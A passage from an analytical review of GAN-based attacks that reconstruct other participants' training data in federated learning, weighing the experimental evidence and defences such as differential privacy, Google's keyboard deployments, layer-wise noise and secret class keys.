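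Wen and colleagues propose measuring two things instead of relying on looks. Suppose $R$ is the set of reconstructed images, $T$ is the set of private images, and $f(x)$ is the private image closest to the reconstruction $x$. Then

$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} d(x, f(x)), \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|f(R)|}{|T|}$$

The distance is low if each reconstruction is close to some private image. The coverage is the share of private images that are the closest match for at least one reconstruction. $R$ and $T$ must be the same size, so that an attacker can't do well just by generating millions of images.

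If Alice has ten photos and the generator makes ten nearly identical pictures of her, all closest to the fourth photo, the distance may be small, but the coverage is only 10 per cent. Sariyildiz and colleagues saw the generator collapse to a single picture, or to noise, in almost all of their attack experiments, although most of those were against a model with their own defence built in. The images printed in 2017 don't show whether the generator collapsed in those experiments too.

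Another obvious fix is to check the pictures with a separate classifier, as Sariyildiz and colleagues did for digits, but the resulting score can be badly wrong. Ho and colleagues took reconstructed faces that did not look like the target person and ran them through classifiers trained on the same people as the attacked model. The classifiers identified between 74 and 98 per cent of them as the target, depending on the attack and the classifier. For photos of random strangers, the figure was below 1 per cent. The reconstructions had picked up patterns that fool classifiers in general, not just the one under attack. A person would have rejected many of these pictures, so it was reasonable to judge the 2017 results by eye. But the tests needed viewers who didn't know the answer, and a count of how often they got it right.

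### Easy classes with a single owner

All ten photos of Alice in the face collection show her from the front against the same dark background. A picture that resembles one of them resembles them all, so these tests can't show whether the attacker recovered one of her photos or learned what she looks like. Melis and colleagues call digits and single-person faces a special case for this reason.

Sariyildiz and colleagues chose the same two data sets to test their defence because the images are easy to generate, which makes the test stricter. That ease makes the test more lenient for an attack, so success on these images is weak evidence that an attack would work on holiday snaps or medical scans. Results for other attacks suggest that the size of the training set matters as well. When Wen and colleagues ran the attack from *The Secret Revealer* on a network trained on celebrity faces, coverage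 fell from 67 per cent with 2,000 training photos to 38 per cent with 20,000, by one measure of similarity.

Hitaj and colleagues also show one class with more varied images, the roughly 6,000 horses in CIFAR-10, which they used with DCGAN. They claim only that the generated pictures show what kind of thing the class contains, and nobody could identify a particular horse from them.

In all of the collaborative tests, only one participant had images of the target class, so the tests don't show what the generator would produce if several did. It could blend their images, or favour those of whoever had the most photos or had trained last.

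Hitaj and colleagues also didn't report how much the attack harmed the model for the other participants. They ran some tests until the model was 97 per cent accurate, so the attack clearly didn't prevent learning there, but they didn't compare the model's accuracy with and without an attacker during training. Wang and colleagues later made this comparison for faces under federated averaging and found that the attack lowered the accuracy substantially and made it swing from round to round.

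## 2018 onwards: when the attack fails and whether a class representative is a leak

In 2017, Hitaj and colleagues wrote that collaborative learning was "fundamentally broken" and did not protect the training data of honest participants. Two groups disputed this in 2018. Melis and colleagues argued that the generated pictures don't show a leak even when the attack works. Wang and colleagues repeated the attack under federated averaging and found that it failed.

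### What would count as a leak

Any useful model reveals something about its training data, because that is the purpose of training. So Melis and colleagues consider it a leak only if an attacker learns more about the training images than about other members of the same class.

If a generated face looks no more like the victim's photos of Alice than like other photos of her, there is no leak by this test.

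The generator draws a class representative, a picture that looks like a typical member of the class. Such a picture resembles the training images only if all members of the class look alike, as they did in the 2017 tests on digits and faces. Melis and colleagues also tried the GAN attack on a class whose members differ, using a model that sorted faces by gender. The faces came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 photos of 5,749 people. Attacking the class "female" produced a generic woman's face, which gave no clue whether any specific woman was in the training data. They think the 2017 results show only that machine learning works as it should.

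Vitaly Shmatikov, one of the four authors, had co-designed the 2015 protocol that the GAN attack targeted, so he was hardly neutral. But the argument doesn't depend on who makes it, and Hitaj and colleagues concede part of it in their 2017 paper. They say that the generated face is not one of the victim's photos, and that people may or may not regard their results as privacy violations.

They think whether a class representative is a leak depends on the context. If the victim's device holds ordinary medical records, the generator produces ordinary records of patients who don't exist, and the attacker may learn nothing of interest. If all the records come from people with cancer, the invented patients have cancer too. If the device holds recordings of speech, the generator would produce babble, but the attacker might still make out the language, or whether the speaker is a man or a woman.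 The attacker also learns something new in the examples of Alice's glasses and the horses labeled "jj3h221f".

Melis and colleagues compare what the attacker learns about the training images with what it learns about the rest of the class, while Hitaj and colleagues compare what the attacker knows after the attack with what it knew before.

| What an attacker might learn | Is it more than the attacker learns about other class members? | Can the 2017 attack reveal it? |
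|---|---|---|
| What Alice looks like, from a class of her photos | No | Yes |
| That class "jj3h221f" contains horses | No | Yes |
| That Alice appears in the photos behind a gender classifier | Yes | No evidence that it can |
| Whether the victim trained on one particular photo | Yes | No evidence that it can |

If the before-and-after comparison were the only test, almost all machine learning would count as a privacy leak. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (De Cristofaro, 2020) gives the example of a model that uncovers a strong link between people's visible features and their genetic risk of a disease. Anyone who knows about the link can then guess a stranger's risk from their appearance, whether or not the stranger's data was used for training. The stranger may well be worse off, but nobody extracted their data. De Cristofaro, who also co-wrote the 2018 objection, therefore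 separates inferences about a population from inferences about the members of the training set.

This works well when the class is a population, such as "female" or "horse", but badly when it is one person, such as "Alice". A fact about the class is then a fact about her, and comparing her training photos with her other photos can't detect the loss of privacy, because both show the same face. An attacker who knew only her name and now knows her face has learned something personal, even though it can't tell which photos the victim had.

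Melis and colleagues doubt that a good face recognition model can hide what Bob looks like, or that it should. They may be right that it can't, which would make the leak hard to prevent, but Bob could still lose privacy. A participant might happily help train a model that recognises Bob in a photo without expecting it to help a stranger produce an image of his face.

The cancer example could pass even the stricter test. Suppose the label is "patient", one hospital supplies all the records for it, and all of its patients happen to have cancer. The generated records would then reveal something that is true of the training data but not of patients in general. Hitaj and colleagues imagined this case but didn't test it.

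Melis and colleagues designed attacks of their own that meet their standard. In one, two participants trained a gender classifier on photos of celebrities, and the attacker tried to tell from the updates whether a particular person was in a batch of the victim's photos. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attacker gives a higher score to a batch with the person than to one without, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was above 0.8 for three of the five people tested, even when half of the photos in the batch showed somebody else.

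This attacker needs photos of a person to learn how that person's presence affects an update, while the GAN attacker needs none. The two attacks reveal different things, and both can be harmful. Someone who knows Alice's face can use the first to find out whether she is in the victim's photos, and someone who doesn't can use the GAN attack to find out what she looks like.

### The attack under federated averaging

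Wang and colleagues tested the attack under federated averaging with 20 participants and the same collection of 40 people's faces. The generator never converged, and its pictures looked like the unrecognisable ones that the 2017 attack had produced without the fake class.

To put a number on this, they generated 400 images with each attack they compared and computed the inception score, a common measure of image quality. It uses a separate classifier that has already been trained:

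$$\text{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives class $y$ for the generated image $x$, and $p(y)$ is the average of that probability over the generated images. If every image gets the same probabilities, the logarithms are all zero and the score is 1, the lowest possible. If half the images are clearly cats and the other half clearly dogs, the score is 2. So a set of images scores high if each one clearly belongs to one class and the set covers many classes.

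| Images | Inception score |
|---|---|
| Real faces | 1.55 |
| Server-side attack, active version | 1.61 |
| Server-side attack, passive version | 1.42 |
| GAN attack by a participant | 1.18 |
| Model inversion | 1.01 |

The server-side attacks are the two versions of Wang and colleagues' own method.

The scores are consistent with the failure Wang and colleagues describe, but they add little evidence for it. The formula doesn't use the private photos, so a generator that drew a convincing face of the wrong person could score very well. The real faces score only 1.55, although a classifier that recognised all 40 people perfectly would give an even mix of their photos a score of 40. The active server-side attack scores higher than the real faces, which would make no sense if the score measured how close the pictures are to real ones.

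Wang and colleagues blame the failure on averaging, which makes the attacker's influence trivial before it reaches the shared model. To illustrate how this could happen with invented numbers, suppose the model gives one of the victim's photos of Alice a probability of 0.9 for Alice, 0.05 for the fake class and 0.05 for everyone else combined. The attacker then trains on its generated pictures, which raises the photo's raw score for the fake class by 3.

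When participants hold equal amounts of data, federated averaging gives the attacker's update a weight of one half with two participants and one twentieth with 20, instead of full weight. If the rise in the raw score shrinks in the same proportion, which is only roughly true in a real network, the victim's next training step changes as follows.

| How the server combines updates | Rise in the fake class's raw score | Probability of the fake class | Correction to Alice's score |
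|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Adds them in full | 3 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Averages two participants | 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Averages 20 participants | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

As before, the correction is 1 minus the probability of Alice. The fake class makes the correction more than five times as large when the server adds the update in full, but makes almost no difference when the server averages updates from 20 participants.

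This also explains why the 2017 attack could succeed with 41 participants, who used the 2015 protocol. The other participants' turns could undo part of the attacker's change before the victim's next turn, but the server never divided the change by 41.

The explanation is incomplete because averaging shrinks the victim's update just as much. If only the victim has photos of Alice, the attacker has as much influence on her class, relative to the victim, as before, and the fake class might still build up over many rounds. The other participants work against this, since their training lowers the fake class's score whenever the model assigns any of their photos to it. If some of them also have photos of Alice, they further reduce the attacker's relative influence on her class. So averaging should make the attack slower and weaker, but the arithmetic isn't enough to show that it must fail.

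If averaging had removed nearly all of the attacker's influence, it's hard to see how the attack could have damaged the shared model's accuracy so much. Perhaps that damage stopped the generator, which needs an accurate model to train against. In that case, the test would be better evidence that the attack ruined its own discriminator than that averaging diluted the fake class.

Wang and colleagues were also presenting a rival attack, so they had little reason to spend time getting the older one to work. They list a learning rate of 0.002 for the shared model, a tenth of the rate Hitaj and colleagues used for faces, and GAN training is sensitive to such settings. They could have tested their explanation in an obvious way, by running the attack with two, five, ten and 20 participants to see whether it got steadily worse, but they report only the test with 20.

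### Later tests, on images and on bank records

Sun, Chong and Ochiai (2021), in *Information Stealing in Federated Learning Systems Based on Generative Adversarial Networks*, had more success. They first attacked a single victim that held CIFAR-10 images converted to greyscale. They then attacked groups of ten honest participants, in tests on handwritten digits and on a similar collection of clothing pictures. In these larger tests, each honest participant had 5,000 images of one class and trained on 50 of them per round. The attacker had no real images. It trained its generator for 500 epochs in every round and gave the generated images an eleventh label.

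The pictures from the larger tests were noisier than those from the two-participant test, but Sun and colleagues say they were still clear enough to identify the private class. If the server averaged the updates equally, the attacker's update made up one eleventh of the average, which is closer to Wang and colleagues' one twentieth than to one half. Sun and colleagues call averaging the most common way to combine updates but don't say that they used it in their tests.

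They waited until the model was 90 per cent accurate before starting the attack. With the digits, this happened in round 42. This is evidence against Gilbert's conclusion that an attacker would have to start in the first round, at least for easy images.

Sun and colleagues also measured the distance between the generated pictures and the victim's real ones. For the digit 1, the average fell from 0.221 to 0.00173 after 49 rounds of the attack. The second figure can't be the distance they define, which is the square root of the summed squared differences over all 784 pixels. A distance of 0.00173 would be a typical difference of about 0.00006 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, while neighbouring shades of grey in an ordinary image file are about 0.004 apart. Two real handwritten 1s differ by far more than that. The fall may still show that the pictures improved, but it doesn't show that the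 attacker recovered the victim's images almost exactly.

The best-documented success under averaging used customer records rather than images. In *Federated Learning for Tabular Data*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had two or three imaginary finance companies train a model on these records. Their attacker gives its generated records an existing label instead of adding the extra output, because the other participants would find a change to the model's shape suspicious.

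In the first test, the model used the records of 5,000 bank customers to predict whether a customer had taken out a personal loan. The attacker had half of the data, but only 1 per cent of the customers in that half had taken a loan. Those borrowers had incomes between about 50 and 150 (the paper gives no unit). After 1,000 rounds, the generated borrowers had incomes between about 100 and 200, which is close to the real range.

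The second test used data on 10,000 credit card applicants, and the attacker had no records of the target class, people who worked for the state.

| State employees | Generated records | Real records |
|---|---|---|
| With secondary education | 64% | 58% |
| With higher education | 34% | 39% |
| Men per woman | 0.84 | 0.3 |

The generator got education roughly right but the balance of men and women badly wrong. Wu and colleagues explain that the attack recovers features that help the model tell the classes apart and misses those that matter little. In the loan data, it did well on age and income but worse on mortgages and family size. For age and income, the generated records were even closer to the real ones than those from two published generators trained directly on the real data.

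There were only two or three participants, so this fits the idea that the attacker's share of the average matters. The false labels also helped, since the generated incomes stayed further from the real ones without them. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping mislabelled records below 5 per cent of the attacker's data, because the shared model otherwise has trouble converging. With that limit, the model's accuracy stayed above 97 per cent. A similar limit might have changed the result of Wang and colleagues' test on faces.

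The bank records also complicate the dispute about class representatives. Customers differ from one another, and no generated record describes a real customer, so by Melis and colleagues' test nothing has leaked. But the bank still loses a secret about its borrowers as a group, such as their typical income, which it may well want to keep from a competitor.

Other groups report successes but give fewer details. *Inference attacks based on GAN in federated learning* (Ha and Dang, 2022) compares three kinds of GAN on CIFAR-10 and Labeled Faces in the Wild, and finds that a Wasserstein GAN, which uses a different training loss, is the most stable. *GAN-Based Privacy Abuse Attack on Federated Learning in IoT Networks* (Hao, Hussain and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on a model trained on digits and another trained on network traffic from connected devices. *On the Security and Privacy of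 Federated Learning* reports that Huang and Xiang reconstructed images that resemble other participants' medical data.

The largest test measured only the harm to the shared model, not what the attackers learned. In *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025) trained several kinds of models on handwritten digits for ten rounds with 50 or 100 participants, a quarter of them hostile. Each attacker had images of seven digits, generated images of the other three and gave them wrong labels. Depending on the experiment, the attackers were active in all ten rounds, only the middle three or only the last three.

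| Model | No attack | All rounds | Middle rounds | Last rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 94.5% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 91.2% |
| Fully connected network | 94.6% | 93.4% | 92.8% | 93.1% |
| Boosted decision trees | 85.3% | 83.3% | 71.1% | 62.5% |

Mapakshi and colleagues call the attack surprisingly weak. The neural networks, whose parameters the server averaged, lost less than four percentage points of accuracy whenever the attackers were active. The trees did much worse, but the server pools trees instead of averaging them. Cruder poisoning, in which the attackers sent exaggerated updates in every round, reduced the convolutional network's accuracy to 9.8 per cent, no better than guessing.

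A quarter of the participants did little harm here, while one participant in 20 did a lot in Wang and colleagues' test. The tasks were very different, and a model trained on ten photos per person is easier to disrupt than one trained on thousands of examples of each digit. Still, the contrast is another reason not to treat the 2018 failure as typical of federated averaging.

### Where the conditions hold

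Several conditions must hold at once for the attack to produce a recognisable likeness of a person and for the attacker to know whose data it came from.

| Condition | A few hospitals or banks | Millions of phones |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns to recognise the private class | Yes, if it is useful | Yes, if it is useful |
| The attacker regularly gets the current model | Yes, in every round | Rarely, if the server picks phones at random |
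| The attacker's update has a noticeable weight | Yes | No |
| The attacker can use a spare or existing label | Usually | Usually an existing one |
| Members of the class look alike | Rarely, for diagnoses or customers | Yes, if each class is one person |
| One participant has all the examples | Sometimes, as with a rare disease | Yes, if each class is one person |

The third and fourth conditions matter only for the active attack. An attacker who wants general facts about a class, like the one in the bank tests, also doesn't need the last two conditions.

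In a phone system of the size that Bonawitz and colleagues suggested, an attacker with one phone would take part in about one of every 1,000 rounds, and its update would make up about one ten-thousandth of the total in that round. De Cristofaro notes that Google uses federated learning on millions of devices, for instance to train keyboards that predict the next word. The classes in the keyboard models are words rather than people, so there would be no face to reconstruct.

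*Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2020) adds that training a GAN takes too much computing power for the attack to suit consumer devices. This is a weaker obstacle, because an attacker who can copy the model off the phone can train the generator on a more powerful computer, and the networks in these tests were small.

Hospitals and banks have enough computing power and take part often enough to attempt the attack. Melis and colleagues used four to 30 participants in their larger tests to match proposals for medical research. Their attacks also weakened as the group grew. On one face task, the AUC was still around 0.8 with 12 participants but fell as more joined. But a class in a medical model is usually a diagnosis shared by many patients at several hospitals, so the generator would produce a typical scan rather than a particular patient's. If only one hospital treats the disease,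 the attacker would know which hospital the examples came from, but not which patients.

Face recognition in a small group comes closest to meeting every condition. If five offices trained a model to recognise their employees, and each had photos only of its own staff, each class would be one person whose photos came from a single office, and each office's update would make up about a fifth of the combined update. But none of the later tests describes a real deployment like this.

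Researchers still take the threat seriously. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) compares the GAN attack with two families of attacks that recover exact training images, and finds that the GAN attack is the only one an ordinary participant can easily carry out. *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) assumes that curious participants will use a GAN to reconstruct other people's data. But it also assumes that they upload accurate parameters, so they can't use the fake class and are limited to the weaker, passive version of the attack.

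All of these demonstrations are experiments that researchers ran on data they already had, not incidents in working systems. A lack of public reports would be weak evidence that nobody has tried the attack on a working system, because the generator and its pictures never leave the attacker's machine. In the passive version, the attacker doesn't upload anything unusual either. The active version might show up as a drop in the shared model's accuracy, which happened with the faces in 2018 but not in the bank tests.

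## 2017 onwards: what differential privacy protects and what it does not

Hitaj and colleagues also ran their attack with the 2015 protocol's optional noise switched on, and still got recognisable digits and faces. They stressed that this was not an attack on differential privacy, the guarantee behind the noise, because the guarantee protected single images and their attack reconstructs what a class of images looks like.

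### One image, or everything from one participant

Training that involves random noise can turn the same images into many different models, some more likely than others. Differential privacy limits how much these probabilities can change when part of the data changes. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, use the standard definition. A training procedure $M$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two adjacent data sets $d$ and $d'$ and any set $S$ of possible models,

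$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the privacy budget. The smaller it is, the closer the two probabilities have to be. The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions.

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 1, $\delta$ is zero, and the two data sets differ only by one photo of Alice. If training without the photo has a 10 per cent chance of producing a model with a particular property, training with it has a chance between 3.7 and 27 per cent, because the two chances can differ by a factor of at most $e^\epsilon$, which is about 2.7. An attacker who finds that property has learned little about whether the photo was there. If $\epsilon$ is 10, the factor is about 22,000, and the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

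The definition does not specify what makes two data sets adjacent. Adjacent data sets differ by one training example in record-level differential privacy, and by all of one participant's examples in user-level differential privacy. McMahan and colleagues wanted user-level protection for language models because one person can type thousands of words and may type the same secret several times.

### The noise in the 2015 protocol

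Shokri and Shmatikov's noise gives record-level protection. Each participant has a privacy budget for every epoch and divides it equally among the values it may upload. It uses eight ninths of each value's share to select the value and the remaining ninth to release it. Selection uses part of the budget because the choice of which values to upload also depends on the images.

In the 2017 tests, participants limited every value to between -0.001 and 0.001, so one image could change it by at most 0.002. The protocol adds Laplace noise, whose average size is normally this maximum change divided by the budget. The protocol allots one ninth of the budget to release, which gives the following amounts of noise.

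| Budget per parameter | Average noise | Noise compared with the cap | Did the model learn? | Did the attack work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00018 | 0.18 times | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 0.0018 | 1.8 times | Yes | Yes |
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 1,800 times | No | No |

Hitaj and colleagues tested privacy budgets of 100 and 10 with two participants, who had the same digits and faces as in the tests without noise. They tried several upload rates and let both participants download the whole model. Training took longer, but the generator still learned once the model did. They also added noise to the test with 41 participants and still called the results very good. With a budget of 0.01, the model's accuracy never rose and the generator produced no clear images.

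"Deep Models Under the GAN" (2017) concludes that the noise stops the attack only by preventing the model from learning. But it reports no results for privacy budgets between 0.01 and 10, a thousandfold range. Some setting in that range might let the model learn something useful while the generator still fails.

Stating the budget per parameter also makes the protection look much stronger than it was. By the simplest accounting, a participant's total budget is the sum of the budgets for every value uploaded. The digit model has 105,707 parameters, so uploading 10 per cent of them at a budget of 10 each gives a total of about 106,000 in one epoch. Uploading all of them at 100 each gives 10.6 million. Even the setting that stopped all learning adds up to about 1,057, and $e^{1057}$ is a number with 460 digits. The next epoch adds the same amount again. More careful accounting can lower these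 totals, especially for many small budgets, but not by enough to make a budget in the millions a meaningful guarantee.

None of the settings in which the attack worked had a strong record-level guarantee, so the tests don't show that such a guarantee would fail. Hitaj and colleagues acknowledge that the privacy budgets in the 2015 protocol are very large and that the effect of the noise is questionable. They mention a newer training method that lowers the total budget to single digits, but they didn't test the attack against it. They argue that the method would make no difference to the attack as long as it protected only individual records.

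### Why protecting each image doesn't hide the class

Suppose the victim has ten photos of Alice. If the victim removes one, the model can still learn almost everything about her face from the other nine. Record-level differential privacy requires only that the model barely depend on any single photo, so a model can meet that requirement and still recognise Alice well.

To hide what the ten photos have in common, the guarantee would have to compare the victim's data with data that contains none of them. The photos can go one at a time. Let $d_0$ be the full data set, $d_1$ the same without one photo, and so on down to $d_{10}$. With $\delta$ at zero, each removal costs a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$:

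$$\Pr[M(d_0) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(d_1) \in S] \le \dots \le e^{10\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(d_{10}) \in S]$$

A budget of 1 per photo becomes a budget of 10 for a group of ten photos, and the bound on the ratio grows from about 2.7 to about 22,000. If a model that has never seen Alice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of recognising her, one photo can raise this to at most 2.7 in 10,000. For ten photos, the bound is above 100 per cent, so it sets no limit. A nonzero $\delta$ also grows, here by a factor of about 12,800, so an allowance of 0.00001 becomes 0.13.

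These are worst cases. The guarantee allows the ten photos to change the probabilities by a factor of up to 22,000, but the actual change may be smaller.

Shrinking the budget per photo to 0.1 would give a group of ten photos a budget of 1, which might be bearable. But the victim in the digit tests had about 6,000 images of each digit and would need a budget of 1/6,000 per image. McMahan and colleagues considered getting user-level protection this way and rejected it as impractical for people with thousands of examples.

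### Hiding a participant's whole contribution

Hitaj and colleagues wrote that user-level differential privacy would protect against their attack. But they didn't see how to build a real system with it, because users behave and share data unpredictably, and they left the problem for future work.

In the same month, McMahan and colleagues published a way to do it, with three changes to federated averaging. The server picks each user at random, independently of the others. It limits the length of every user's update, treated as one long list of numbers. And it adds noise in proportion to that limit. If $C$ is the limit, $m$ is the expected number of users in a round, $z$ sets the amount of noise, and all users have equal weight, then

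$$\Delta_k' = \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_k \Delta_k' + \text{noise}\right)$$

where the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of $zC$. A user with ten photos and a user with ten thousand both get at most $C$, so the same noise can hide either one's whole contribution.

They tested this on a model that predicts the next word, using text from 763,430 users and a $\delta$ of one in a billion. Accuracy on this task is low even without noise, because many different words could come next.

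| Users per round | Privacy budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100, no noise | None | 17.6% |
| 5,000 | 4.6 | 17.5% |
| 1,667 | 2.3 | 17.0% |
| 1,250 | 2.0 | 16.3% |

With a privacy budget of 4.6, the model lost almost no accuracy but needed about 60 times as much computing. More users would strengthen the privacy guarantee, because each would be less likely to take part in a given round. McMahan and colleagues calculated that the same training with 100 million users would have a budget of 1.2.

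### Google's keyboard

According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Google first used a formal user-level guarantee in its Android keyboard in February 2022, for a model that predicts the next word in Spanish. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported more than twenty such models and a rule that every future neural language model in the keyboard must have a guarantee. Although it is called user-level, the guarantee covers one device, so a person with two phones gets less protection.

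Phones take part only when they are charging and on Wi-Fi, so the server can't pick users at random as the 2017 method requires. Google uses an algorithm that doesn't need random selection. It adds noise that is correlated from round to round, and its privacy guarantee depends on how often a phone takes part and how long it waits in between.

Google reports its budgets on another scale, $\rho$, where smaller values also mean stronger privacy. A standard formula converts $\rho$ to an $\epsilon$ of at most $\rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$. The last column below uses this formula with $\delta = 10^{-10}$. Tighter formulas give slightly lower values.

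| Keyboard model | Reported | $\rho$ | $\epsilon$ at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (Spain), first version | 2022 | 0.81 | 9.4 |
| Spanish (Spain), later version | 2023 | 0.35 | 6.0 |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 2023 | 1.86 | 14.9 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 2023 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| English, in production before the 2026 test | 2026 | 0.641 | 8.3 |
| English, new system | 2026 | 0.215 | 4.7 |

The Spanish model's privacy budget fell mainly because Google made each phone wait 144 hours between rounds instead of 24. The two Portuguese models show how much the number of users matters. Xu and colleagues estimate 0.83 million devices for Portugal and 16.6 million for Brazil.

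*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's new system, in which phones encrypt their training data and upload it instead of computing updates themselves. Only approved programs inside protected server hardware can decrypt the data, and these programs do the training and add the noise. Google publishes the programs in a public log, so outsiders can check the privacy guarantee that the noise is meant to provide, which they had to take on trust in the older system.

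Because all the data arrives before training starts, the new system can spread each phone's contributions evenly. For one English model, the old system used a phone up to eight times in 5,000 rounds, at least 561 rounds apart. The new one used it at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, the model with the smaller privacy budget did about as well on typing speed and how often people corrected words.

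Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has known security limitations, and the largest models they have trained in it had ten million parameters. But the design also hinders the 2017 attack. A phone uploads once and doesn't need the shared model during training, so an attacker can't train a generator against each new version or send back new fakes. The attacker would have only the models that Google releases.

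### A class that only one participant has

Millions of people type the same common words, so a keyboard model can learn them without depending on any one person. In a face recognition model, one participant may have all the photos of Alice. User-level protection, which limits how much the model depends on any one participant, then conflicts with the goal of recognizing her.

If the victim does not take part, the model is not trained on photos of Alice. Suppose such a model would still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of recognising her reliably. Leaving out $\delta$, differential privacy by definition limits how far the victim's photos can raise that chance.

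| Privacy budget | Largest possible factor | Chance that the model learns to recognise Alice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | At most 0.27% |
| 4.7 | 110 | At most 11% |
| 9.4 | 12,000 | No limit |

With a budget of 1, the GAN attack almost certainly fails, because the model almost certainly contains nothing about Alice for the generator to learn. But the participants can't use it to recognise her either.

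With the larger budgets, the bound alone guarantees little, but the noise may protect more than the bound guarantees. In the 2023 keyboard models, $z$ was 7, so the noise in each parameter was typically seven times as large as the longest update the server accepts from one phone. A pattern from only one phone is unlikely to survive that much noise, but one sent by thousands of phones can, because their updates add up.

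User-level differential privacy doesn't hide classes that many participants share. A generator can still learn what a typical horse looks like, because this depends little on any one participant's photos. This is a problem when the class is a person. If a thousand of Alice's friends each have photos of her, the guarantee covers each friend's contribution, but the model may still learn the face of Alice, who isn't a participant.

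The problem is worse in small groups. With 6,500 phones in a round and $z$ at 7, the noise in each parameter of the average is about a thousandth of the limit $C$. With five hospitals and the same $z$, it is 1.4 times $C$, which is more than the length of the longest update a hospital may send. User-level protection is therefore least practical in the small groups where a participant can most easily carry out the GAN attack.

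Xu, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Generate Image Embeddings with User-level Differential Privacy*, found a partial way around the conflict for faces. Their network has a main part, which turns a photo into a list of 128 numbers, and a last layer with separate weights for each person. With ten million people, the last layer would have 1.28 billion parameters, compared with about 24 million in the main part. Each user's photos mostly affect the weights for the few people in them, but noise has to be added to every weight in the layer.

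They therefore left the last layer out of the shared model. In each round, small groups of users train a temporary last layer, discard it, and pass on only their changes to the other layers. The finished network has no output for Alice. It recognises people by checking whether two photos produce similar lists of numbers, which works even for faces it never saw in training. A participant with no photo of Alice therefore has no score that it can train its generator to raise.

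On synthetic faces, the network recognised 72.4 per cent of matching pairs while accepting one in 1,000 non-matching pairs, compared with 75.5 per cent without privacy protection. Xu and colleagues trained on 9,047 identities, but the privacy budget of 3.9 is an extrapolation to ten million users, with about 131,000 in each round. They also combined the photos of several users in a data centre, which participants who keep their photos to themselves can't do.

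### Who has to add the noise

To protect Alice from other participants, the noise must enter the shared model before they receive it. Either Alice or the server can add it. Noise that the attacker adds doesn't protect her, and an attacker who adds none still can't remove anyone else's.

If the server adds the noise, participants have to trust it to do so. They may also have to trust it with their separate updates, though secure aggregation can hide those from the server. Xu and colleagues combined secure aggregation with server-added noise for the English and Spanish keyboard models, which made training noticeably slower.

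If each participant adds noise before uploading, the server doesn't see a clean update either. But each participant must then add enough noise to hide its own update without relying on the others' noise. The total noise grows with the square root of the number of participants, so with 6,500 participants the average contains about 80 times as much noise as when the server adds it once.

### Noise by layer, tested against a generator

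*LaDP-FL* (Li, Gui and colleagues, 2026) aims to make the noise that participants add less damaging by varying the amount from layer to layer. Each participant adds no noise to layers with small weights, on the theory that these layers matter little for predictions and reveal little to an attacker. It compares each remaining layer with the same layer in the shared model, and adds more noise the more alike the two are, because the shared model then reveals more about the participant's layer.

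Li and colleagues tested this with 100 participants, ten of them active in each round. One curious participant had no images of the private class and used the passive version of the GAN attack. They judged the reconstructions by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features that a separate network detects in generated and real images of the class. A higher distance means a worse reconstruction.

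| Noise | Small colour photos (CIFAR-10) | Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8 | 24.4 |
| Uniform across layers | 110.7 | 66.1 |
| By layer | 121.0 | 83.1 |

The shared model was also more accurate with the layer-wise noise. On the colour photos, with a budget of 0.2 per round, it reached 77.8 per cent, compared with 58.4 per cent for uniform noise. If a generator's success depended only on the model's accuracy, as Hitaj and colleagues argued, the more accurate model should have given the attacker better pictures. This is weak evidence against their argument, because overall accuracy doesn't show how well the model recognised the private class.

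The formal guarantee is less convincing. It covers one image at a time, and the budget applies to each round separately. The value of $\delta$, 0.02, is too large to give much protection, because a participant with 500 images could publish each of them in full with a probability of 2 per cent, about ten images per round, and still meet the definition. The layers without noise also weaken the protection, because the participant uploads their exact values, which depend on the private images.

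It is also odd that Li and colleagues have the participants add the noise. They assume a fully trustworthy server, which could protect the participants from each other with less noise by adding it once. In the main tests, the other 99 participants all had images of the private class, so the results don't show what happens when only one does. An active attacker would be a harder test, and noise can even help an attacker who poisons the training, because it makes the manipulated updates harder to spot.

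## 2019 onwards: defences that hide class scores or alter training images

Noise strong enough to hide one participant's photos of Alice also stops the model from learning to recognise her. Other researchers wanted to block the generator while keeping the model accurate. Sariyildiz and colleagues hide the class score that the generator is trained to raise, and Zhang and Luo distort the images that the victim trains on.

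### Class keys

In the system that Sariyildiz and colleagues designed, the shared network gives no class scores at all. It turns an image $x$ into a list of $d$ numbers, $\phi_\theta(x)$, scaled to length one. Before training, each participant draws a random list of the same size and length for each of its own classes. This list is the class key, $\psi_c$, and the participant keeps it secret. The score for class $c$ is

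$$g_\theta(x, \psi_c) = \langle \phi_\theta(x), \psi_c \rangle$$

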